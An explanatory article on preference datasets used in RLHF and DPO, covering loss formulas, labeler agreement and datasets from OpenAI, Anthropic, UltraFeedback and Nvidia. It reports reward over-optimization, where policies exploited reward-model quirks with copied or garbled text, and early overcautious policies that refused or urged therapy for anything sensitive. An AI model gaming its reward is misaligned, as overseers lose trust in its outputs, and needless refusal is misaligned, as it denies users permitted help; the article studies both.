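# Preference data: the comparison datasets behind RLHF and DPO

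## What a preference dataset contains and how models learn from it

Preference data record which of two or more language model outputs a person or another AI system judged to be better. Developers use them to train assistants toward qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as clarity, tact or the right amount of detail. The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model on the recorded judgments without a separate reward model. In both methods, the language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

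Comparisons are attractive because judging a response is easier than writing one. Someone who would struggle to write a good wedding speech can usually tell which of two is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts this among the core intuitions for why preference data work so well.

### One record

An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
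|---|---|
| Prompt | How long should I boil an egg? |
| Response A | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one. Start timing once the water boils. |
| Response B | Nine minutes. |
| Choice | A |
| Strength (optional) | Slightly better |
| Labeler (optional) | No. 212 |
| Reason (optional) | B gives one time, whatever kind of yolk the person wants. |

Without the optional rows, this is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, defines the usual dataset as a long list of such triples. The labeler is the person who makes the choice, whether a crowdworker, a contractor or a researcher. If a language model makes the choice instead, it is called an AI judge. The prompt may be a whole conversation, in which case the labeler normally judges only the last reply.

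"Chosen" means only better than the alternative, not necessarily correct, as Lambert points out. Both egg answers could be wrong and the pair would still be a valid record. Labelers also make mistakes, such as rewarding a confident tone when the answer is false, and the pair alone doesn't reveal them.

The optional fields vary by project. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had labelers choose from six grades, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justify their choice in writing. They left out a "tie" option to make labelers look harder at small differences, but let them say that neither response was valid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a nine-point confidence scale. They also measured how often each labeler agreed with the researchers, which requires a record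 of who made each choice.

Much of this detail is lost before training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues sent each pair to three to five labelers, averaged the three judgments closest to one another and rounded to the nearest whole number. Two slight votes for the first response and one for the second (-1, -1 and 1) average -0.33, which rounds to zero. They excluded pairs that rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples, and the 10% of tasks on which even the three closest judgments were far apart. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the zero-average pairs in its public release but also left them out of reward-model training. The model may therefore never be trained on the cases that divided people most.

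### Pairs, rankings and ratings

A labeler can also rank several responses. Ranking four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst yields six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. K responses yield K(K-1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time to speed up collection.

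But six pairs from one ranking are less informative than six separate judgments, because each response appears in three of the pairs and a single misreading of it can spoil all three. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, memorizing the examples instead of learning the general pattern. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step solved the problem. A ranking also can't record circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, which separate comparisons can reveal.

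Labelers can also rate each response separately, often from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated response as chosen, but equal ratings produce no pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had both ratings and direct comparisons for the same responses. They found that labelers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

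Ratings show whether both responses were good or both were bad, which pairwise comparisons don't record. A reward model can also learn to predict the ratings directly. In the same study, this approach scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, against 91.5 for the standard pairwise method. Combining the two methods gave the best score, 94.1. On these figures, the format makes a modest difference.

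### From choices to scores

Training a reward model on pairs requires some link between a choice and a score. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale. Each response has a score r, and

```
P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A - r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
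```

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

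The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss (with natural logarithms, here and below):

```
loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected)
```

Suppose the reward model gives egg answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a probability of 0.69 that a labeler prefers A. If the record has A as chosen, the loss is 0.37. If it has B as chosen, the loss is 1.17. Training pushes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. In this example, a label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes them more than twice as hard as one that confirms them, whether the labeler misclicked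 or really disagreed.

With enough labels, the pulls toward A and B balance. If 84 of every 100 labelers would choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.66, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.84. In practice, many projects follow Stiennon and colleagues, who usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. The reward model must then estimate the split from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

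The standard loss does not account for strength of preference, and Lambert reports that most developers discard this information. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the score gap, so that stronger preferences required a wider gap, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the strength, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". This raised their pairwise model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7, while the Llama 2 margin left it at 91.5.

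### How RLHF uses the score

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The risk is that the policy drifts into strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model never met anything like it in training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage:

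```
reward = r(response) - beta * log(policy probability / reference probability)
```

The natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The constant beta sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. With that value, a response that scores 1.2 and is 4 nats (about 55 times) more probable than under the reference model gets a reward of 1.2 - 0.05 × 4 = 1.0. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

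### Why DPO can skip the reward model

RLHF as just described needs a second model and a reinforcement learning loop that is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that neither is strictly necessary. Their argument starts from the fact that "maximize the score minus the drift penalty" has an exact solution. For any prompt, the ideal policy is

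```
ideal(y) = reference(y) * exp(r(y) / beta) / Z
```

Here y is a response. The formula takes the reference model's probability for y, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by Z so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. This is useless as a recipe, since Z is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the score instead:

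```
r(y) = beta * log(ideal(y) / reference(y)) + beta * log Z
```

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a preference through the ideal policy and the reference model alone. Putting the policy under training in place of the ideal one turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

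```
loss = -log sigmoid(beta * (gain_chosen - gain_rejected))

where gain = log policy(y) - log reference(y)
```

In DPO, the policy also serves as its own reward model, with beta times the gain as the score.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both gains are zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen egg answer has gained 3 nats relative to the reference model while the rejected one has lost 2. The margin is then 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

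The loss would be the same if the chosen response had *lost* 2 nats and the rejected one 7. The formula doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable, and Lambert describes runs in which both probabilities fall, the rejected one faster. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that no labeler compared. It is still unclear how much harm this does in practice.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. By September 2026, however, Lambert had cited several later reports in which reinforcement learning did slightly better. One suspected cause is that plain DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, rather than from the current outputs of the model being trained.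 Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

### What an agreement rate implies

Both losses treat each label as correct, so it matters how often a second labeler would have made the same choice. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. Random guessing between two responses gives an agreement rate of 50%.

Suppose every pair has a more popular answer and each labeler independently picks it with probability 0.84. Two labelers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

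```
0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73
```

The 73% agreement rate in this simple model is close to what early projects measured. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement between labelers, and Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6%. In the model, only 16% of labels go against the majority, so the 27% disagreement rate is not the share of bad labels. A reward model that always identified the more popular answer would match only 84% of individual labels.

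Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers all chose independently, with the same chance of picking the better summary, the expected figure would be 78%. This simple model averages over large differences between labelers and between comparisons. Agreement rates in the project ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

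The calculation treats labelers as interchangeable, and so does the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues explicitly assume that a single hidden reward generates all the preferences. Each response then has the same score for all labelers, who disagree only by chance. On this view, a labeler who picks "Nine minutes" has the same taste as everyone else but happened to make the less likely choice.

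But the agreement rate would also be 73% if 84% of labelers always preferred the fuller answer and 16% always preferred the short one. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because labelers who chose the short answer by chance would mostly switch, while those who always prefer it would not. Comparing each person's choices across many prompts would also work, if the dataset records who made each choice. The standard losses use neither kind of information.

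## Human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of short video clips of an agent and choose the one they preferred. Human time was scarce, so the researchers tried to ask as few questions as possible. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

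The clips had to be short for the same reason. *SP3O* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, still uses short segments because a person would struggle to compare two car journeys that each last hours.

### A model that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped these because good labelers used the scale differently from one another and their standards drifted as the model changed. Also, when most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The team switched to asking for the best of four responses, which also spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options.

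Simple goals needed little data. After a model was trained on 5,000 comparisons of how to continue a story in a "positive and happy" way, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

Summarization went less well. With 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The original model sometimes copied, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so copied summaries tended to win. The reward model learned to score them higher, and the policy produced more of them. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and found the copying model accurate in 26 on Reddit and 29 on news. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in only 8 and 19, respectively, because it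 paraphrased badly and often swapped names.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the preference for copied summaries. Labelers also preferred them to the human-written ones, in 96% of cases on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were mainly checking for copying, because it is quick to check whether a sentence appears in the source. The team missed the problem at the time, partly because they were collecting labels while the policy trained, which left little time for quality control.

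The labels were also noisy. On these four-way choices, where guessing gives 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The main text reports that they agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. An appendix table instead gives those figures as the agreement between labelers, and lists researcher-labeler agreement as 44% and 38%. In both versions, researcher-labeler agreement was above chance but well below the researchers' agreement with one another. If the appendix is right, labelers agreed with each other on summaries more than they agreed with the researchers. That would happen if the labelers relied on the same shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

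### OpenAI's Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, redesigned the data collection. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream and supervised the labelers closely.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Filtering reduced about 3 million posts to 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). About two thirds of those posts were about relationships. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, some written by models and some by the post's author, and the public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

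Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a small first group. New labelers went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Before comparing two summaries, labelers read each one without seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might not have noticed after reading the post.

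The researchers monitored the labelers throughout the project. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which showed who disagreed with whom. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards drifted over the months, they included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and the original posters' summaries in most batches. Each side's win rate stayed roughly constant.

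On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The ranges overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them about 73% of the time across the full training data.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself. In one post, a woman planning her wedding feared that trying on dresses would make her cry about her absent mother, and that this would offend her future mother-in-law. She also had trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three the second.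 More training would be unlikely to settle such a case unless labelers were told whether coverage or accuracy mattered more.

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. The test was somewhat uneven because the team had spent thousands of labeler hours on comparisons and could not afford an equally careful set of human-written summaries for the larger model to imitate.

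More comparisons made the reward model only slightly more accurate at predicting labelers' choices. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points.

### Length bias and over-optimization

The trained models wrote longer summaries than the original posters did. Labelers had a fair reason to like longer summaries, which can cover more of the post within a 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and the supervised model of the same size. With length held constant, labelers would still have preferred the feedback model's summaries to the original posters' about 65% of the time.

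But the reward model favored length more than people did. The team asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other labelers and the reward model to choose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, both preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (the main text gives 63%). This is length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher than their quality justifies. A reward model can learn this bias from a weak pattern in the labels. In tests on model-written Reddit summaries, choosing the longer one matched the labelers' choice only 54% to 57% of the time.

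Over-optimization is a more general problem, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well for reasons other than quality. To see when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Labelers then compared the results with the original posters' summaries. The summaries improved with light training but got worse with more, even as their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

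One of these policies was about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Other summaries ended in pleas such as "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but no labeler would have preferred them to a normal sentence.

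Detecting the problem with human comparisons at each stage is expensive. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model while also scoring it with the second. The two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the first. Larger reward models were more robust. The check can miss some failures because both models learned from the same workers and may make the same mistakes.

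### From summaries to general requests

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended comparisons from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. About 40 contractors ranked responses to 33,000 training prompts, most of them from OpenAI customers and some written by the contractors. Each ranking yielded six or more pairs, for a total of about 200,000 or more. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, the researchers trained it on rankings from four fifths of the contractors and tested it on rankings from the rest. Its accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out contractors, compared with 72.4% on those it had learned from.

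Two aims can conflict, such as when a user asks for help with something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They left the harder design decisions to later work. Anthropic instead collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") came from live chats. A worker wrote a message to the model, saw two replies and chose one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, and the worker chose again at the next turn. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

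For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data they acted as red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The replies came from three successive groups of models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
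|---|---|---|
| An early assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing the best of several drafts (usually 16) as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

To counter over-optimization, Bai and colleagues collected the later groups of comparisons from their best models at the time, because a reward model trained only on mediocre replies is unreliable on good ones. To separate the effect of better replies from that of more data, they trained one policy on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first group and another on an equally large mix of all three. Workers clearly preferred the second policy's replies. The comparisons also became harder to predict as the replies improved. The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first group, 70% from the second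 and 67% from the third.

Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. Most of the data came from workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the team first assessed them. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They didn't filter workers by agreement. When they checked about 320 comparisons afterwards, researchers and workers agreed about 63% of the time. If labelers choose independently and are all equally likely to pick the more popular answer, that rate means each picks it about 75% of the time.

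### Why the two goals were hard to combine

Training a reward model on the red-team data means treating the reply that the worker did *not* choose as the preferred one. This reversal is simple but important. Ziegler and colleagues once introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Because their instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only that kind of text while the researchers were asleep.

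The larger difficulty was that each conversation continued from the more harmful reply. Suppose a red-teamer asks for help robbing a bank, and one reply refuses while the other offers a few tips. The red-teamer picks the tips, so both replies at the next turn follow an assistant that has already started to help, and the red-teamer again picks the worse one. A reward model can learn from reversed labels which reply is less bad, but after the first turn the data contain almost no examples of an assistant handling a dangerous conversation well.

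Bai and colleagues found that recognizing a harmful request and refusing it is easier to learn than being helpful. A policy could score well on red-team prompts with little more than "I can't answer that". Several early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. These policies were over-optimized for harmlessness and undertrained on helpfulness. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

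The goals also conflicted in the reward models. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. The team partly addressed the conflict in the policy by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

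To achieve this, they recommended that other developers let workers choose the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction. But in early trials of that format, some workers made mistakes in the data because they were confused by having to provoke the model into harm and then pick its least harmful reply.

### Close supervision or a varied crowd

OpenAI's researchers spent time teaching labelers a shared standard. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied conversations and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking. The agreement rates don't show whether this worked, because open-ended chat may be harder to judge than short summaries, and the researchers suspected that their 320 comparisons were an unusually difficult sample.

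Some evidence supports relying on crdowworkers' labels. On those comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices. Training on many labels can average out individual mistakes. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labels workers had given with low confidence made the reward model worse, and that leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't help. Those workers had already passed OpenAI's training, however, so the result is stronger evidence for keeping noisy labels than for skipping supervision.

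Averaging labels can't remove a habit that most labelers share. The copied summaries of 2019 are the clearest case, and Anthropic's data contain a milder one. Bai and colleagues didn't expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to give replies with invented links higher scores, and more labels from the same workers would reinforce the error.

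Shared habits can also distort the evaluation. Anthropic's workers preferred its final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues treated this result with caution. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that a win among the same pool of labelers shows only that the model fits their judgments, which may not match what the developers wanted. OpenAI's later summarization team compared its labelers' judgments with its own, and the two agreed 73% of the time on the evaluations behind the team's main result.

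## AI judges and newer human datasets, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic's first assistants tended to refuse sensitive requests, partly because of how the company had collected its harmlessness labels. To fix that with human labels, the company would have had to pay people to provoke and judge tens of thousands of unpleasant replies again. In December 2022, it reported an experiment that used a language model as the labeler.

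### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 short principles about harm. A model trained only for helpfulness first answered red-team prompts, criticized its answers using a principle and rewrote them. The team trained a new model on the rewrites. That model wrote two replies to each red-team prompt, and an AI judge answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better fitted a randomly drawn principle. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the reply more typical of "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".

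This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one per prompt. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335. Humans still labeled the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and a single reward model learned from both sets.

The researchers built each label from the probabilities that the AI judge gave to the answers "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled to add up to 1. If the judge gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the label is 0.75 for A, and the reward model learns to predict 0.75 instead of 1. These soft labels worked much better than plain choices. Larger models judged more accurately when they reasoned in writing first, but the reasoning usually named a winner, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a target of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6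 for a target of 0.99. Without the limit, policies learned to give more extreme replies.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. However, part of the improvement may come from a clearer goal rather than from AI labels being better than human ones. The workers who compared the final models were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasion, but the workers whose labels trained the older assistant were not.

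An advantage of using written principles is that they are easy to change. Over-trained policies scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would have required collecting new labels.

### How UltraFeedback turns scores into pairs

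UltraFeedback, first released in October 2023, published AI labels for general requests. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including user-shared ChatGPT conversations and questions with false premises. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that a family's writing style would appear in both good and bad responses.

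GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. It had a written description of each score level and had to explain its scores. In a separate step, it critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score out of 10.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia, and why was it chosen?" The responses and scores below are invented:

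| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Canberra, with one sentence on the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| B: Canberra, with three lively paragraphs on the rivalry and a wrong founding date | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| C: "Canberra." | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| D: "Sydney, because it is the largest city." | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

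A developer who averages the four aspect scores gets A as the chosen response, while one who uses the overall score or helpfulness alone gets B. The same judge's ratings can therefore produce opposite preference pairs. Averaging also weights truthfulness and helpfulness equally, which is a value judgment, even if unintended.

The rejected response is chosen separately, and the choice affects what the policy learns. Pairing A with D teaches it to avoid a gross error, while with B as the rejected response it learns that a wrong date is worse than two extra paragraphs. Using all six pairs for every prompt would give about 384,000 pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because they don't pair tied responses.

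UltraFeedback tested how well GPT-4's scores reflected human preferences by training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the scores, averaged across aspects, and comparing its choices with human choices in four datasets. The model matched the human choice 66.8% of the time on average. A version also trained on human-labelled data reached 71.0%, but the added data came from three of the four sources used in the test. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on those three, and only from 65.1% to 65.2% on the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons of answers to questions. The model seems mainly to have learned preferences specific to particular datasets from the extra human labels. Using GPT-4's overall scores instead of the averaged ones lowered the combined model's average accuracy to 69.9%, mostly because of a three-point drop on WebGPT.

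### A scoring error and the Zephyr model

In late 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla sorted UltraFeedback's chosen responses by score and found that GPT-4 had given some of them both the top score of 10 and a scathing critique. According to the bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), responses with the lowest overall scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores such as 10. A very poor response could therefore become the chosen one.

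Argilla identified about 2,000 problem examples, less than 1% of the roughly 256,000 responses. But a response wrongly scored 10 will usually be ranked first for its prompt. If each problem example belonged to a different prompt, about 3% of prompts would have one of their worst responses marked as chosen. Argilla used the four aspect scores instead for its own model, Notus.

By then UltraFeedback had already helped to produce a popular chat model, Zephyr. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to one UltraFeedback pair per prompt. For each pair, they describe choosing the response with the highest mean score and rejecting one of the other three at random. Always rejecting the worst response would have made the task easier and the data less varied. However, Argilla found the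 overall-score errors in Zephyr's published training set too, which is hard to reconcile with the use of mean scores and suggests that some pairs may have had the worse response marked as chosen.

Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human labels. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Llama 2 Chat was ten times larger and had learned from more than a million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval, another chat test, Zephyr scored slightly lower, at 90.6% against 92.7%. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench and had also labelled Zephyr's training data, so some of Zephyr's MT-Bench score could reflect a fit to GPT-4's preferences.

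### The case for AI judges and its limits

AI labels are cheap. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of labelling the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at about $10,000. GPT-4o judged responses to 271,000 prompts, so the cost was roughly four cents per prompt.

AI judges can also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs. Ties were allowed, so guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote in 68.6% of cases. It did worse on mathematics, coding and logic, where it declared fewer ties and more losses than the students. When an expert worked out the correct answers,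 the results were close to the students' verdicts.

A judge that agrees with people on average can still have systematic biases. GPT-4 favors its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, and UltraFeedback's pool contained both. AI judges also tend to prefer longer responses. Because the same judge labels every pair, no labelers with different biases offset its own.

*Helpful or Safe?* measures how much preference labels depend on what the judge is asked to value. It compares the recorded order of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with the rankings of three scorers. Two general-purpose reward models matched the recorded order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data matched it only 45.2% of the time, slightly but significantly below chance. A figure near 50% is unsurprising because UltraFeedback's makers deliberately added no safety conversations.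 A developer who treats "chosen" as a general mark of quality would miss that the labels give almost no guidance on safety.

### Why Nvidia went back to people

Nvidia used human raters partly because AI companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs, which makes GPT-4's labels legally risky for a business. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) released the human ratings in *HelpSteer2* under CC-BY-4.0, which permits commercial use. They kept only the users' messages from shared ChatGPT conversations and generated most of the replies with Nvidia's own models.

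The second reason was quality. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can't be more accurate than GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 picked the right response in 86.0% of RewardBench's pairs, well below the score of the best reward models trained on human labels.

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated each response on five qualities, and two more rated it if the first three differed widely on helpfulness. Nvidia measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more than small ones. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable labelers and kept only the three closest ratings. It rose to 0.791 after Nvidia deleted the samples on which raters still differed widely. The final dataset excludes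 about half of all ratings. The later kappa figures partly reflect this filtering, since discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

Training results give better evidence of quality. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 73.9 after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which is more than ten times larger. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 after training on HelpSteer2, higher than any other model listed at the time. But ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8, so careful human labels had no clear advantage. Nvidia later objected that RewardBench favors reward models trained on GPT-4's output because GPT-4 decided some of the benchmark's correct answers.

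HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, is about four times larger and replaced generalists with specialists:

| Subset | Samples | Extra requirement for labelers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering experience |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency |

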